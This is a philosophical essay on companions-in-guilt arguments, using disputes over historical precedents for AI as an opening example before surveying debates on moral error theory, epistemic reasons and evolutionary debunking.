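# Companions-in-guilt arguments and doubts about historical precedents for AI

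## What a companions-in-guilt argument is and why it bears on AI precedents

A companions-in-guilt argument is a reply to a skeptic that doesn't dispute the skeptic's premises. It shows that the same reasoning, if it worked, would also undermine something the skeptic accepts. Philosophers use the strategy mostly in ethics, against people who doubt that there are moral facts or that anyone could know them. The name goes back to J. L. Mackie, who in 1977 advised defenders of objective morality to look for "companions in guilt". But the strategy can be used against any selective skeptic, someone who doubts one kind of belief or inference but trusts others.

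Disputes about AI contain plenty of selective skepticism. Nobody can yet observe AI systems far more capable than people in every respect, so writers reason about them from cases they can observe. They use electricity to suggest that a powerful technology spreads slowly, and nuclear weapons to suggest that governments can contain one. They use chimpanzees to suggest that a species loses control of its future once a cleverer one appears, and evolution to suggest that a selection process can produce minds with aims of their own. Past cases used in this way are called precedents, and the stock objection to all of them is that AI is different.

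AI differs from its proposed historical precedents, but every new case differs from every old one. Next winter's influenza will differ from last winter's, and an engineer who has built forty bridges has never built one at the next site. If any difference were enough to block an inference, nobody could learn from experience. People who reject the precedents because AI is different don't believe that, so they have to say which differences block the inference and why. This applies to both optimists and pessimists about AI, since each camp tends to reject the other's precedents and keep its own.

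### The general form and the ways out

The argument has four steps.

1. The skeptic's principle: any inference with feature F is unjustified. (The skeptic adds that the doubted inferences have F.)
2. The parity premise: inferences in some domain that the skeptic trusts have F too.
3. The good-standing premise: the trusted domain is in order, and its inferences are often justified.
4. Conclusion: the skeptic's principle is false, and the argument that relied on it fails.

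Steps 1 and 2 together imply that the trusted inferences are unjustified. Step 3 denies this, so one of the three must be rejected, and the defender expects it to be the principle. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the strategy, Cowie and Rowland give a toy example. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality widely and persistently. People also disagree about the age of the earth, which geologists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-earth creationists at about 6,000, and that disagreement shows no sign of ending either. Yet neither side concludes that the earth has no age. So widespread disagreement cannot by itself show that there are no facts to disagree about.

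In the AI case, F is reasoning from one case to a different one, and the trusted domain is ordinary learning from experience.

A skeptic can avoid the conclusion by denying parity. For example, another worry about morality is that moral properties seem to have no location or causal effects, so it is unclear how anyone could find out about them. The traditional companion is mathematics, because numbers have no location or causal effects either. Cowie and Rowland report that skeptics reply that mathematics appears indispensable to the best scientific explanations and so gets indirect support from the success of science, while morality gets none. If they are right, mathematics and morality are not in the same position.

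Another way out is to accept the wider skepticism. Given the claim "if moral skepticism is true, so is mathematical skepticism," someone sure of mathematics will reject both skepticisms (modus tollens), while someone sure of moral skepticism will accept both (modus ponens). Cowie and Rowland reverse these labels. Accepting both is less unreasonable than it sounds, since Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field raised the same worry about mathematical knowledge independently of ethics. How hard that is to do depends on the companion. According to the survey article *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, an argument that implies we know nothing of the external world puts far more pressure on a skeptic than one with a milder conclusion.

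The remaining option is to narrow the principle so that F discredits an inference only when some further condition also holds. Richard Rowland tries this for disagreement. He grants that geologists know the age of the earth although creationists dispute it, and proposes that knowledge survives disagreement when one's own view is more parsimonious, or when one has unanswered arguments and can explain why the other side went wrong. He thinks moral opinions rarely qualify. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the parsimony condition sorts the cases correctly, given how strange the physics behind modern science is. This is a fair doubt, and it shows that the skeptic needs both a reason for the restriction that was not chosen to get the desired result and a condition that the trusted domain really meets. A rule that differences matter only when the subject is AI would protect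 everything else the objector believes, but nobody would have a reason to accept it.

### Analogy and entailment

Cowie and Rowland distinguish two kinds of companions-in-guilt argument, following a 2007 book by Hallvard Lillehammer. In an argument by analogy, the doubted domain and the trusted one only share the feature that raises the doubt, as morality and geology both involve disagreement. In an argument by entailment, the trusted domain depends on the doubted one. The survey's example comes from Hilary Putnam's work. If ordinary scientific practice presupposes that there are moral facts, then an argument that there are none also undermines science, whether or not moral and scientific judgments resemble each other.

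Lillehammer remarks that companions by entailment are also companions by analogy, but the reverse does not hold. If science rests on moral facts, then whatever threatens those facts also threatens science, so the two share at least that weakness. But two things can share a weakness even if neither rests on the other.

Both kinds of companion appear in arguments about AI precedents. The inference from nuclear weapons to AI and the inference from last winter's influenza to next winter's are companions by analogy, since each goes from one case to a different one. A critic might object that history is no guide because AI will improve too fast. Presumably the critic bases this on the record of earlier AI systems, so the objection itself depends on an inference from past cases to a new one. If no such inference is any good, the critic loses the reason for objecting. This is companionship by entailment,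 and it is harder to escape, because pointing to a difference between the two inferences does not remove the dependence.

### Reid on reason and the senses

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used a companions-in-guilt argument in 1764, two centuries before it had that name. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*, he answers a skeptic who trusts reason but not the senses. The skeptic holds that only reason can judge truth, so a person should give up any belief that reason cannot support, including the belief that there is a tree outside the window. Reid asks why he should believe reason more than perception, since both came "out of the same shop" and were made by the same artist (quoted from the edition called *The Philosophy of Reid*). If the artist has passed off one faulty product, he may well pass off another.

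Reasoning and the senses both lack independent proof that they are reliable. Derek Brookes, who edited the *Inquiry*, explains this through Descartes, who hoped to show that our faculties are trustworthy by proving that a good God made them. Any such proof uses reasoning, so it already assumes that reasoning can be trusted. If skeptics trust one faculty without proof, they need a reason not to trust the others. If they trust no faculty without proof, they can't rely on reasoning either, including the reasoning that led them to doubt the senses.

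Reid saw that an opponent might respond by distrusting reason as well. He gave three reasons to keep believing in external objects anyway. First, he cannot stop believing in them. Second, stopping would be imprudent, since a man who disbelieved his senses would walk into posts and end up in a madhouse. Third, the belief has not misled him in the past. The first two are reasons to keep believing, but they leave open whether the belief is true. The third looks like evidence, but Reid can know about his past success only through memory and the senses, and according to Brookes, Reid himself agreed that perception cannot be used to show that perception is reliable.

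Sir William Hamilton, a later editor of Reid, objected in a footnote that the common origin can also count against belief in external objects. People believe that external objects exist only because they believe that they perceive them directly. A philosopher who gives up the belief in direct perception has accepted that one natural belief is false, and so cannot defend the existence of the objects by saying that natural beliefs are trustworthy. The reply works only for someone who still accepts both beliefs.

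Reid thought that experience can give us reason to doubt some of the things we trust by instinct more than others. Children believe what they are told as readily as what they see. As they grow up, being lied to weakens their confidence in testimony, while the regularity of nature strengthens their confidence in the senses.

### Arguing from one case to another

An appeal to a precedent is usually an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T has Q too, or something like it. S is the source, the case we reason from, and T is the target, the case we draw a conclusion about. The premises give the conclusion some support but do not guarantee it, and a disanalogy, a respect in which source and target differ, may weaken that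 support.

Reid also gave the textbook example of an argument from analogy. In 1785 he noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does, and that several have moons, and he concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they have inhabitants. There are sensible reasons both for and against the argument. Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because it claims so little, whereas John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we know so little about the planets' other properties, any of which might matter.

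A rule for such cases would help, but nobody has formulated an acceptable one. The obvious candidate, that support rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences, fails because some similarities and differences have no bearing on the conclusion. In Peter Achinstein's counterexample, "has the same color as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Counting therefore settles nothing until someone has said which similarities and differences are relevant, and that depends on the subject. John Norton goes further and argues that no general principle underlies analogical inference, and that each inference depends on particular facts about its target.

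The objection that "AI is different" is weaker than it sounds if it comes without further explanation. Even Hume, who was strict about analogies, held that departures from similarity "diminish proportionably the evidence", so a small difference would leave most of the evidence in place.

### Doubt about one inference and doubt about all

Hume also raised a doubt that applies to every inference from experience. He published the argument in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748, and Henderson reconstructs it in *The Problem of Induction*. People expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking bread always has. This inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume's doubt concerns what could support that principle.

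Hume allows two kinds of reasoning, and neither can show that the future will resemble the past. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, establishes only what one cannot deny without contradiction, and one can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Probable reasoning draws on experience, but it already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to support that assumption would be circular. If an inference needs such support to be justified, the expectation about the loaf is unjustified. Some recent commentators do not attribute this conclusion to Hume and take him to be making a claim about what produces the expectation. He accepted that people have it and attributed it to custom, a habit of mind that no reasoning creates or prevents.

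Inductive skepticism is the view that observed cases give no reason to believe anything about unobserved ones. Hume's argument for it would apply even to two loaves from the same oven, because it doesn't rely on any difference between them. The complaint about AI precedents starts from a difference between AI and the earlier cases. But if its principle is that any difference is enough to make a precedent uninformative, it leads to the same conclusion as inductive skepticism, because the next loaf is always a different loaf on a different day. The parity premise is easy to defend against that unrestricted principle.

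The good-standing premise is stronger here than in most disputes in ethics. Bertrand Russell thought that if Hume's problem has no solution, there is "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". A number of philosophers hold that it has none, and some have tried to live with the result, for instance by arguing that science relies on induction less than people suppose. So it is possible to reject the premise, but this is a strange choice for anybody with views about AI, because it undermines the forecast that AI will turn out safe as well as the forecast that it will not. We can also accept the premise without solving Hume's problem, as long as it is more credible than the principle used to challenge it.

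A doubt about a single inference works differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a clear example of one from negligence law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee harm from carelessness, and the consumer had no chance to examine the product. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair had caused a lift to fall, even though a lift is very different from a bottle of ginger beer. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. That difference removed part of the reason for holding the manufacturer liable, but the principle still applied to bottles and lifts.

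### What the argument can establish

A successful companions-in-guilt argument establishes less than its users sometimes want. Cowie and Rowland note that it shows the skeptic has gone wrong somewhere without showing which premise is false, and that it leaves open what the right view of the disputed subject is. At most it shows that an objection is too strong. The inference under attack may still be bad for some other reason, just as the legitimacy of everyday induction does not justify the inference from swans to line segments.

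This distinction is easy to lose in disputes about AI. The objection that "AI is different" would also rule out learning from influenza or bridges. Pointing this out answers the objection as it stands, but it adds no support for the nuclear precedent. Anyone who wants to use that precedent still has to show that the feature they carry over to AI depends on something the two cases have in common.

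## Moral facts and reasons for belief

Moral error theory is the view that moral judgments are claims about moral facts, and that they are all mistaken because no such facts exist. On this view, people sincerely believe that torturing prisoners is wrong, but nothing makes that belief true. Many recent companions-in-guilt arguments target this theory, most often by comparing moral facts with the reasons people have for believing things on the evidence. Critics have raised several objections to this comparison, and some are general enough that they could undermine any parity argument, including the one that compares AI precedents with everyday induction.

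### Why categorical reasons look strange

Mackie's 1977 book makes the classic case for the error theory. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (Cowie 2015) sets out this kind of case in two premises, one about what people mean and one about what exists. Suppose a woman sees a stranger being cruel for fun and judges that he ought to stop. She assumes that he has a reason to stop, perhaps the suffering he causes, and that he has it even if he enjoys the cruelty and local custom allows it. Philosophers call such a reason categorical because it applies to a person whatever he wants. The reason to carry an umbrella isn't categorical, because it doesn't apply to someone who likes getting wet.

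The other premise is that there are no categorical reasons. Mackie thought they would be "queer", unlike anything else in the universe. Richard Garner, who loosely follows Mackie, asked where a categorical demand could come from. When a parent tells a child to be home by ten, the demand comes from the parent, and the demand to move out of check comes from the conventions of chess. A categorical demand would come from neither a person nor a convention, and Garner found it hard to make sense of "a demand without a demander". If moral judgments presuppose such demands and there are none, the judgments are mistaken.

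### Cuneo's core argument

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo replied that this reasoning would also abolish epistemic facts, which are facts about what a person has reason to believe given her evidence. Wittwer, in *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, gives an example. The statistics on life expectancy give a woman reason to believe that she will die before her 120th birthday, and they do so however badly she wants to live longer. Her wishes make no difference here either, and nobody is issuing a demand. The review of *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives Cuneo's core argument in five lines, which amount to this:

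1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo argues for line 1 on the grounds that moral and epistemic facts share the features that trouble error theorists. Both are categorical. *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (Cowie 2014) lists four further features that Cuneo takes them to share: disagreement, explanatory dispensability, resistance to reduction, and a link to motivation. People disagree about what the evidence supports, much as they disagree about right and wrong. It seems possible to explain why people hold their moral and epistemic beliefs without assuming that any of them are true. Both kinds of fact depend on ordinary descriptive facts, yet it is hard to see how they could simply be descriptive facts. And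 both are supposed to motivate the people who recognize them.

Cuneo defends line 2, the claim that epistemic facts exist, by describing what would follow if it were false. There would be no reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts, and no belief would be justified or irrational. Cuneo thinks there would also be no valid arguments, because the premises of a typical argument are offered as evidence for its conclusion. In an interview with 3:16am, he says that accepting this position means giving up a great deal.

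Lines 3 to 5 go further than companions-in-guilt arguments usually do. Cowie restates the argument in the usual weaker form, whose conclusion is only that the case for moral error theory fails, and attacks that version.

### Cowie's case that the strategy cannot work

Cowie accepts that epistemic facts exist and that they share all the troublesome features of moral facts. He still concludes that the companions-in-guilt strategy must fail, whatever companion one chooses. His reasoning starts with an arbitrary argument, X, for the existence of epistemic facts.

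1. If X does not work, the good-standing premise lacks support. So suppose that it works.
2. Either a parallel argument, X*, gives sufficient reason to believe in moral facts, or no such argument exists. If none exists, epistemic facts have something in their favor that moral facts lack, and the parity premise is false. Cowie calls this the objection from disparity. So suppose that there is an X*.
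3. X* is then enough by itself to refute the error theory, and the comparison with epistemic facts does no work. Cowie calls this the objection from redundancy.

Self-defeat is an example of disparity. If there are no epistemic reasons, then nobody has an epistemic reason to believe that there are none. Even if this discredits epistemic error theory, moral error theory has no such problem, because people could have excellent epistemic reasons to believe that there are no moral reasons. Redundancy arises if the objection is instead that it is absurd to say no belief is better justified than any other. It is also absurd to say that there is nothing wrong with torturing babies for fun, but anyone persuaded by this parallel has already rejected moral error theory.

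Cowie supports this with a comparison from mathematics. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam defended belief in numbers on the ground that science cannot do without them, but they did not extend this defense to abstract objects that science does not need, such as the more exotic sets. Cowie thinks epistemic reasons should be treated like numbers. We may have to admit them because denying them is self-defeating, but this does not support admitting other categorical reasons that can be denied without self-defeat.

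Cowie means his argument to hold for every companion, so it should also apply to inferences about next winter's influenza. Suppose we trust inferences from one winter to the next because people have checked many of them. Nobody has checked an inference about AI systems far more capable than people, so if the influenza inference depends on those past checks, the AI inference lacks that support. If the AI inference has enough support of its own, the comparison with influenza is unnecessary.

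### Das and Cosker-Rowland reply

Ramon Das and Cosker-Rowland (2016, *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*) both answered Cowie. (Cosker-Rowland is the Rowland who wrote the *Introduction* with Cowie.) According to Wittwer, both object that Cowie's standard for parity is too demanding. The error theorist objects to moral facts because they are categorical, so the parity premise requires only that epistemic facts be categorical too, not that the grounds for believing in the two kinds of fact be the same.

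Zhou and Borchert illustrate the point in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* with a woman called Alice, and credit Das with a similar point. Alice doesn't believe in ghosts or ghouls, because both are spooky and she thinks spooky things do not exist. Then science establishes that there are ghosts. Alice accepts this but still rejects ghouls on the ground that spooky things do not exist. She can no longer give that reason, because she now believes in a spooky thing. She may have another reason to reject ghouls, such as their uselessness to science, but her case against them then rests entirely on that reason.

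This seems right, and it also resolves the influenza case, because one good inference from last winter to next refutes the unrestricted objection to differences, whatever made us trust that inference. Cowie's argument does show, however, that the influenza record lends no support to the nuclear precedent, which users of precedents may overlook.

Cowie could retreat to the weaker principle that we should presume categorical reasons don't exist unless there is special support for them. Zhou and Borchert consider a version of this. If Alice saw a ghoul in a graveyard, she could reasonably start believing in ghouls but still doubt vampires, because magical beings might exist and still be rare. They answer that it makes no more sense to call categorical normativity rare than to call sets rare. I think this answer is too quick, because we can require special support before accepting a kind of fact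 without having any view about how many such facts there are.

Cosker-Rowland gives a better answer by treating moral and epistemic reasons as instances of the same relation. A fact can be a reason to do something or a reason to believe something, and the two differ only in what the fact supports. If so, someone who accepts epistemic reasons already accepts the relation, and moral reasons add more instances of it but no new kind of thing. The only remaining objection would be that we should posit as few instances as possible. Cosker-Rowland thinks this consideration is weak and easily outweighed by the fact that rejecting moral reasons implies that much of ordinary thought is mistaken.

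An example shows how this is supposed to work. A father comes home from a remote island and finds that his small daughter can answer every question about it, even when the islanders got the internet. He knows there is no explanation for this. He should still doubt clairvoyants in general, but he should not be surprised when she answers the next question about the island correctly.

Cosker-Rowland uses the same reasoning to reject the comparison with mathematics. Followers of Quine and Putnam think that only what science needs exists, so they reject sets that science doesn't need. Nobody holds the corresponding view that a thing exists only if denying it is self-defeating, since that would mean almost nothing exists.

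The strength of this reply depends on whether being a reason is the same relation for beliefs and for actions. Cosker-Rowland offers some linguistic evidence that it is. The two uses of "reason" are related in meaning, unlike "bank" for a river and for money, and a single "is a reason" can govern both a belief and an action in one sentence. This evidence is rather weak, because we also speak of reasons when we mean causes or the rules of a game. Cosker-Rowland also allows that epistemic reasons might reduce to ordinary facts, but argues that if moral reasons do too, they are not strange either. The reply would fail if epistemic reasons could be reduced and moral ones could not.

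Wittwer judges that Das and Cosker-Rowland had the stronger position in this exchange. I agree about the 2014 argument, but by 2015 Cowie had taken up the challenge and rebuilt his case around reduction.

### Reducing reasons to evidence

The new argument starts from a departure board that shows a train leaving at 8:25. An error theorist can accept that the board makes an 8:25 departure likely while denying the further claim that she has a categorical reason to believe in it. Cowie concludes that examples of everyday reasons for belief will not persuade her unless such reasons simply are facts about evidential support, meaning facts about one thing making another more probable. She can reject any reasons that go beyond these facts and still accept the evidence. Reasons that are only facts about evidential support are categorical but no stranger than probabilities, and accepting them does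 not make moral reasons any less strange.

Heathwood (2009), in *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments*, had already defended the identification using a test that G. E. Moore made famous in ethics. If someone proposes that "good" just means "pleasant", we can grant that a thing is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so the two words do not mean the same thing. Heathwood thinks this test defeats reductions of moral facts but not the reduction of epistemic ones. He proposes, roughly, that it is reasonable for a person to believe something when it is likely to be true given her background information. Once we grant that it is likely, he thinks, there is no further question whether believing it is reasonable.

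Critics reply that the definition still relies on normative ideas. The survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* mentions three places. First, we have to say how likely is likely enough, and the natural answer is "likely enough for belief to be permissible". Second, we have to say what counts as background information, and "what she justifiably believes" is also normative. Third, likelihood itself may just be the confidence that a reasonable person would have. In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Kyriacou and Cuneo also maintain that realists can keep both Cuneo's argument and the open-question argument.

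The first worry seems manageable, since we could drop the cutoff and speak of degrees of confidence. The last is more serious because it would make the definition circular. Heathwood answers that wet streets make it reasonable to be more confident that it rained because they make rain more probable, and not the other way round. Cowie adds that science plainly needs probabilities but less clearly needs norms. I find Heathwood's order of explanation persuasive in the rain example, but it does not settle what probability is.

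A defender of parity can also ask why reasons for belief should reduce when reasons for action do not. Cowie answers partly by pointing to a difference in psychology. On the standard view, nobody acts without some desire, but people form beliefs without wanting to. So anyone who thinks a genuine reason must be able to motivate will have trouble with reasons for action that are independent of all desires, but no comparable trouble with reasons for belief. This explains the difference only for people who accept that view of reasons, as many error theorists do.

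### How far the guilt is shared

Jonas Olson, another error theorist, argues in *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018) that both the parity premise and the conclusion people draw from it can plausibly be rejected. According to Zhou and Borchert, he appeals to the function of belief, which is to help people get around in the world by carrying mostly correct information. Reasons for belief can then be facts about what helps beliefs serve this function, much as a fact about oil can be a reason to service an engine.

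Zhou and Borchert object that morality may have a function too. David Copp has suggested that moral norms help people cope with the problems of living together. If having a function is enough to make epistemic reasons respectable, it could do the same for moral reasons, which would lead to a modest moral realism instead of an error theory. Olson needs to explain why a function would make epistemic reasons respectable but not moral ones.

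They also argue that reasons for belief cannot be a matter of tracking the truth. In their example, a Ouija board gives wrong answers to ordinary questions and then names the winning lottery numbers. Someone who bets on those numbers is irrational even if the board has a secret magical link to the lottery. This is a good objection to a theory that counts only actual reliability, but not to Heathwood's account, because nothing in the bettor's information makes the board's answer likely.

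Wittwer attacks parity on grounds other than categorical reasons. Some error theorists argue that moral facts are not part of the best explanation, usually an evolutionary one, of why people hold moral beliefs, and that we should deny the existence of whatever our explanations do not need. Cuneo's supporters can reply that epistemic facts are equally unnecessary for explaining epistemic beliefs. Wittwer grants this but says it does not put moral and epistemic facts in the same position.

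Ockham's razor, the principle used in the argument against epistemic facts, is itself an epistemic norm because it tells us what we ought to believe. Anyone who uses it this way must accept at least one epistemic fact while concluding that they should believe there are none. Wittwer calls this self-effacing and thinks it is irrational to hold both attitudes at once. The corresponding argument against moral facts doesn't have this defect, since the razor is not a moral norm. Wittwer suggests that mathematics is protected in a similar way to epistemic facts, because we need numbers to count the entities that rival explanations posit.

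I am not sure that this defeats the companions-in-guilt argument. A defender could say that Wittwer has found a fault in the unrestricted razor, since applying it everywhere eliminates the razor too. The error theorist would then have to restrict it, perhaps by exempting whatever we must assume to reason at all. That restriction looks principled, because the reason for it doesn't depend on wanting to keep epistemic norms while rejecting moral ones. If it is, Wittwer's conclusion survives, because epistemic norms qualify for the exemption and moral norms apparently do not.

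### Accepting the wider error theory

Bart Streumer accepts parity and the consequence that Cuneo thought unacceptable. He holds that all normative judgments are mistaken, including judgments about what anyone has reason to believe. This is less drastic than it sounds if there can still be evidence, because one can then say that there is strong evidence for the theory even though there is no reason to believe it. Inductive skeptics cannot say this about their own view, because they give up the evidence as well.

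The theory still implies that a person in pain has no reason to believe that she is in pain. Zhou and Borchert reply that a long philosophical argument is more likely to contain a mistake than this implication is to be true. People hearing Zeno's paradoxes for the first time may not be able to say what is wrong with them, but they can reasonably go on believing that things move.

Streumer answers that nobody can believe his theory. He thinks a person cannot believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it, and anyone who understands the theory sees that it implies there is no reason to believe it. So our inability to believe it is what we should expect if it is true, and cannot count against it.

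Zhou and Borchert describe a student whose professor convinces her that no belief is justified, because every attempt to justify one runs in a circle, goes on forever or stops arbitrarily. She will presumably still believe that there is a table in front of her. So a person can believe something, in the ordinary sense of the word, while thinking that there is no reason to believe it. Streumer says that his use of "belief" is partly stipulative, but the objection from pain relies on the ordinary sense. His theory might still be true, but the claim that we cannot believe the theory does little to defend it.

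### Prudence and pain

Other philosophers have looked for a companion closer to morality. In *Pain for the Moral Error Theory?*, Guy Fletcher uses prudential judgments, which concern what is good or bad for a person. He argues that if moral error theory is true, then so is an error theory about prudence, and no outcome is ever better for someone than another. Severe pain would then be no worse for a person than comfort.

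The obvious objection is that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, so prudential reasons are not categorical. According to the survey, this objection is too hasty. People who grow up under oppression may adapt their desires to it, and people also want things because they are misinformed. Satisfying either kind of desire may do them little good. Even if wellbeing depends on satisfying desires, it does not follow that the word "good" in "good for her" reduces to facts about desires.

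But an error theorist may not lose much by giving up prudential facts. Fletcher thinks this is as bad as giving up epistemic facts. The survey disagrees, because losing epistemic facts might also threaten science, while losing prudential facts would not obviously do comparable damage. It makes a similar point about aesthetic judgments. Prudential and aesthetic judgments may well be in the same position as moral ones, but an error theorist who already denies that torture is wrong may be willing to give them up too.

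### Sharing a feature without sharing the problem

An error theorist who objects to categorical reasons usually does so because she thinks that they would be irreducibly normative, or that they would be demands nobody makes. If Heathwood is right, reasons for belief are categorical only because wishing does not change what the evidence makes probable. The parity premise would then be true as a claim that moral reasons and reasons for belief are both categorical, but false as a claim that both face her objection.

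The same can happen with precedents, where the shared feature is that the precedent differs from the new case. The differences between one winter's influenza and the next may be of a kind that mattered little in past winters, but a critic may fear that AI differs from nuclear weapons in exactly the respects that made the weapons controllable. To answer that critic, a defender of the nuclear precedent has to examine how the differences affect whether AI can be controlled.

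## Evolutionary doubts about moral belief that spread to other beliefs

An evolutionary debunking argument is meant to discredit a set of beliefs, usually moral ones, by explaining how natural selection produced them. Moral error theorists deny that there are moral facts, but a debunker can accept that there are some. The debunker's objection is that we hold our moral beliefs only because they helped our ancestors reproduce, so we shouldn't trust them. But natural selection also shaped eyesight, counting and the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. If an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs, it may also discredit the beliefs we form in these ways.

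### Street's dilemma and Joyce's argument

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the claim that value judgments affect reproduction. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would soon die, and one that thought it ought to attack its young would leave few descendants. In Street's account, selection acted on cruder inherited tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than on finished opinions such as "one ought to return favors". These tendencies then influenced what people judge on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and our considered moral opinions would presumably differ too. Street admits that the biology is speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

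Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of everybody's attitudes. A realist has to say how natural selection relates to these truths. If there is no relation, letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which will get there only by luck. Street says reflection can't correct the course, because people test each value judgment against others, and selection influenced those too.

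The realist might say instead that selection favored ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that value judgments linked circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and left more descendants as a result. This explanation doesn't require the judgment to be true. It also covers the human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Many people now think this tendency is a moral error, so we can't explain it by saying that our ancestors had grasped a moral truth.

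Street concludes that realism is false. If values depend on our attitudes, it is no surprise that our attitudes are a guide to them. Richard Joyce, the other leading debunker, targets moral beliefs themselves. He argues that if we can explain them without assuming that any are true, they lose whatever benefit of the doubt we gave them. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, agrees with Joyce that debunking would undermine moral beliefs rather than realism. If we learn that the man who told us about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, we stop believing what he said about the bird, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think.

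### The parity reply from mathematics

In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, Joyce accepts that his reasoning would be absurd if it also showed that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He therefore grants the good-standing premise for arithmetic and has to deny parity. He does so because, he argues, we can't see how the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped anyone to survive unless it were true. For example, if two people are hiding behind bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right, someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 may decide that it is safe to come out.

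Clarke-Doane's earlier paper, *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), argues that the evolutionary challenge is as much a problem for mathematical realism as for moral realism. The equation 1 + 1 = 2 is about numbers, but what matters to the person in the bushes is a fact about lions. If there is exactly one lion on the left, exactly one on the right, and no lion in both places, then there are exactly two. Logicians can state this using only words like "some", "all" and "identical", without referring to numbers. *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* describes the thought experiment that Clarke-Doane builds on this. If 1 + 1 really equalled 0 while the logical facts about lions stayed the same, the true belief about numbers would be the dangerous one.

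Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a fact about lions can't explain why arithmetic is useful in general. Clarke-Doane could appeal to a more powerful logic that makes claims about all properties at once, but he concedes that knowledge of such a logic may be as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. De Cruz (2016), in *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, draws on psychology. Humans and other animals have an evolved ability to detect discrete quantities, and she proposes that the way it works favors realism about numbers, at least at first sight. If she is right, Joyce may be able to keep arithmetic and reject morality, but he would then need a contested claim about numbers to pass his own test.

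Clarke-Doane also asks what fault the evolutionary explanation could reveal in moral beliefs. It might show that we would have held them even if they had been false, but most philosophers think that basic moral truths, like mathematical ones, could not have been false. It might instead show that we could easily have had different, and so false, beliefs, but not if selection was bound to give us the ones we have. Clarke-Doane suggests that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to suspect one of these two faults. He calls this principle Modal Security and admits that it may be wrong. Others think that debunkers are really complaining about a missing explanation. Cowie and Rowland report that Cowie examined this reading and found that debunking arguments still work equally well, or equally badly, against morality and mathematics.

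### Proof of reliability and evidence of error

Many realists answer Street by pointing to moral truths that selection apparently led us to. Derek Parfit, for example, says that pain is bad and that selection may have caused us to believe it. Street replies that this begs the question, because the belief about pain is one of the beliefs under suspicion. Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), grants that a good reason here must be independent of the beliefs in doubt. She then distinguishes two principles a debunker might be using.

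Vavova distinguishes two principles about when you cannot rationally maintain a belief. NO GOOD applies when you have "no good reason to think that your belief is true", and GOOD applies when you have "good reason to think that your belief is mistaken". NO GOOD requires us to prove that our beliefs are reliable before we may keep them, while GOOD lets us keep them until someone produces evidence of error. Vavova compares this to the difference between presuming a defendant guilty and presuming him innocent.

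Street accepts something like NO GOOD, and Vavova shows that it would also discredit perception. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we have to set aside everything we learned through any of the senses, we have nothing to test them with. Reid raised a similar difficulty for people who trust reason but not the senses. The demand for proof also makes the evolutionary argument pointless, because someone who makes that demand doesn't need the theory of evolution to doubt our beliefs. We know about evolution only through observation, so the demand discredits the theory along with everything else.

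Street supports her principle by comparing a man who believes that Hayes was the twentieth president because a hypnotist made him believe it with a man who learned it at school. Vavova agrees that evolution is more like a careless hypnotist than a teacher, but denies that NO GOOD captures the difference between the two men. GOOD can explain it. We know that hypnotists don't usually plant true beliefs about history, so the hypnotized man has a positive reason to think he is wrong.

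If GOOD is the right principle, debunkers have to show that our value judgments are probably mistaken. In one version of her argument, Street counts judgments about what we have reason to believe as value judgments. People take the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat as a reason to think the next one will. Street says selection favored this habit because it led to true beliefs about tigers, not because our ancestors had perceived an independent truth about reasons. Vavova replies that a debunker who calls all such judgments into question can't offer a reason to believe they are mistaken.

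A debunker who targets only moral judgments avoids that problem but has to claim that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones. This is plausible partly because of what we already believe about morality. For instance, suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, but we think racial discrimination is wrong. If we have to set aside all our moral beliefs, then for all we know selection favored exactly the right ones. If we may use some of them, we may also use the belief that pain is bad, and Parfit's answer is available again.

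Street could say that she doesn't accept moral skepticism and only wants to show that realism leads to it. Vavova answers that showing this would still require the same evidence of error.

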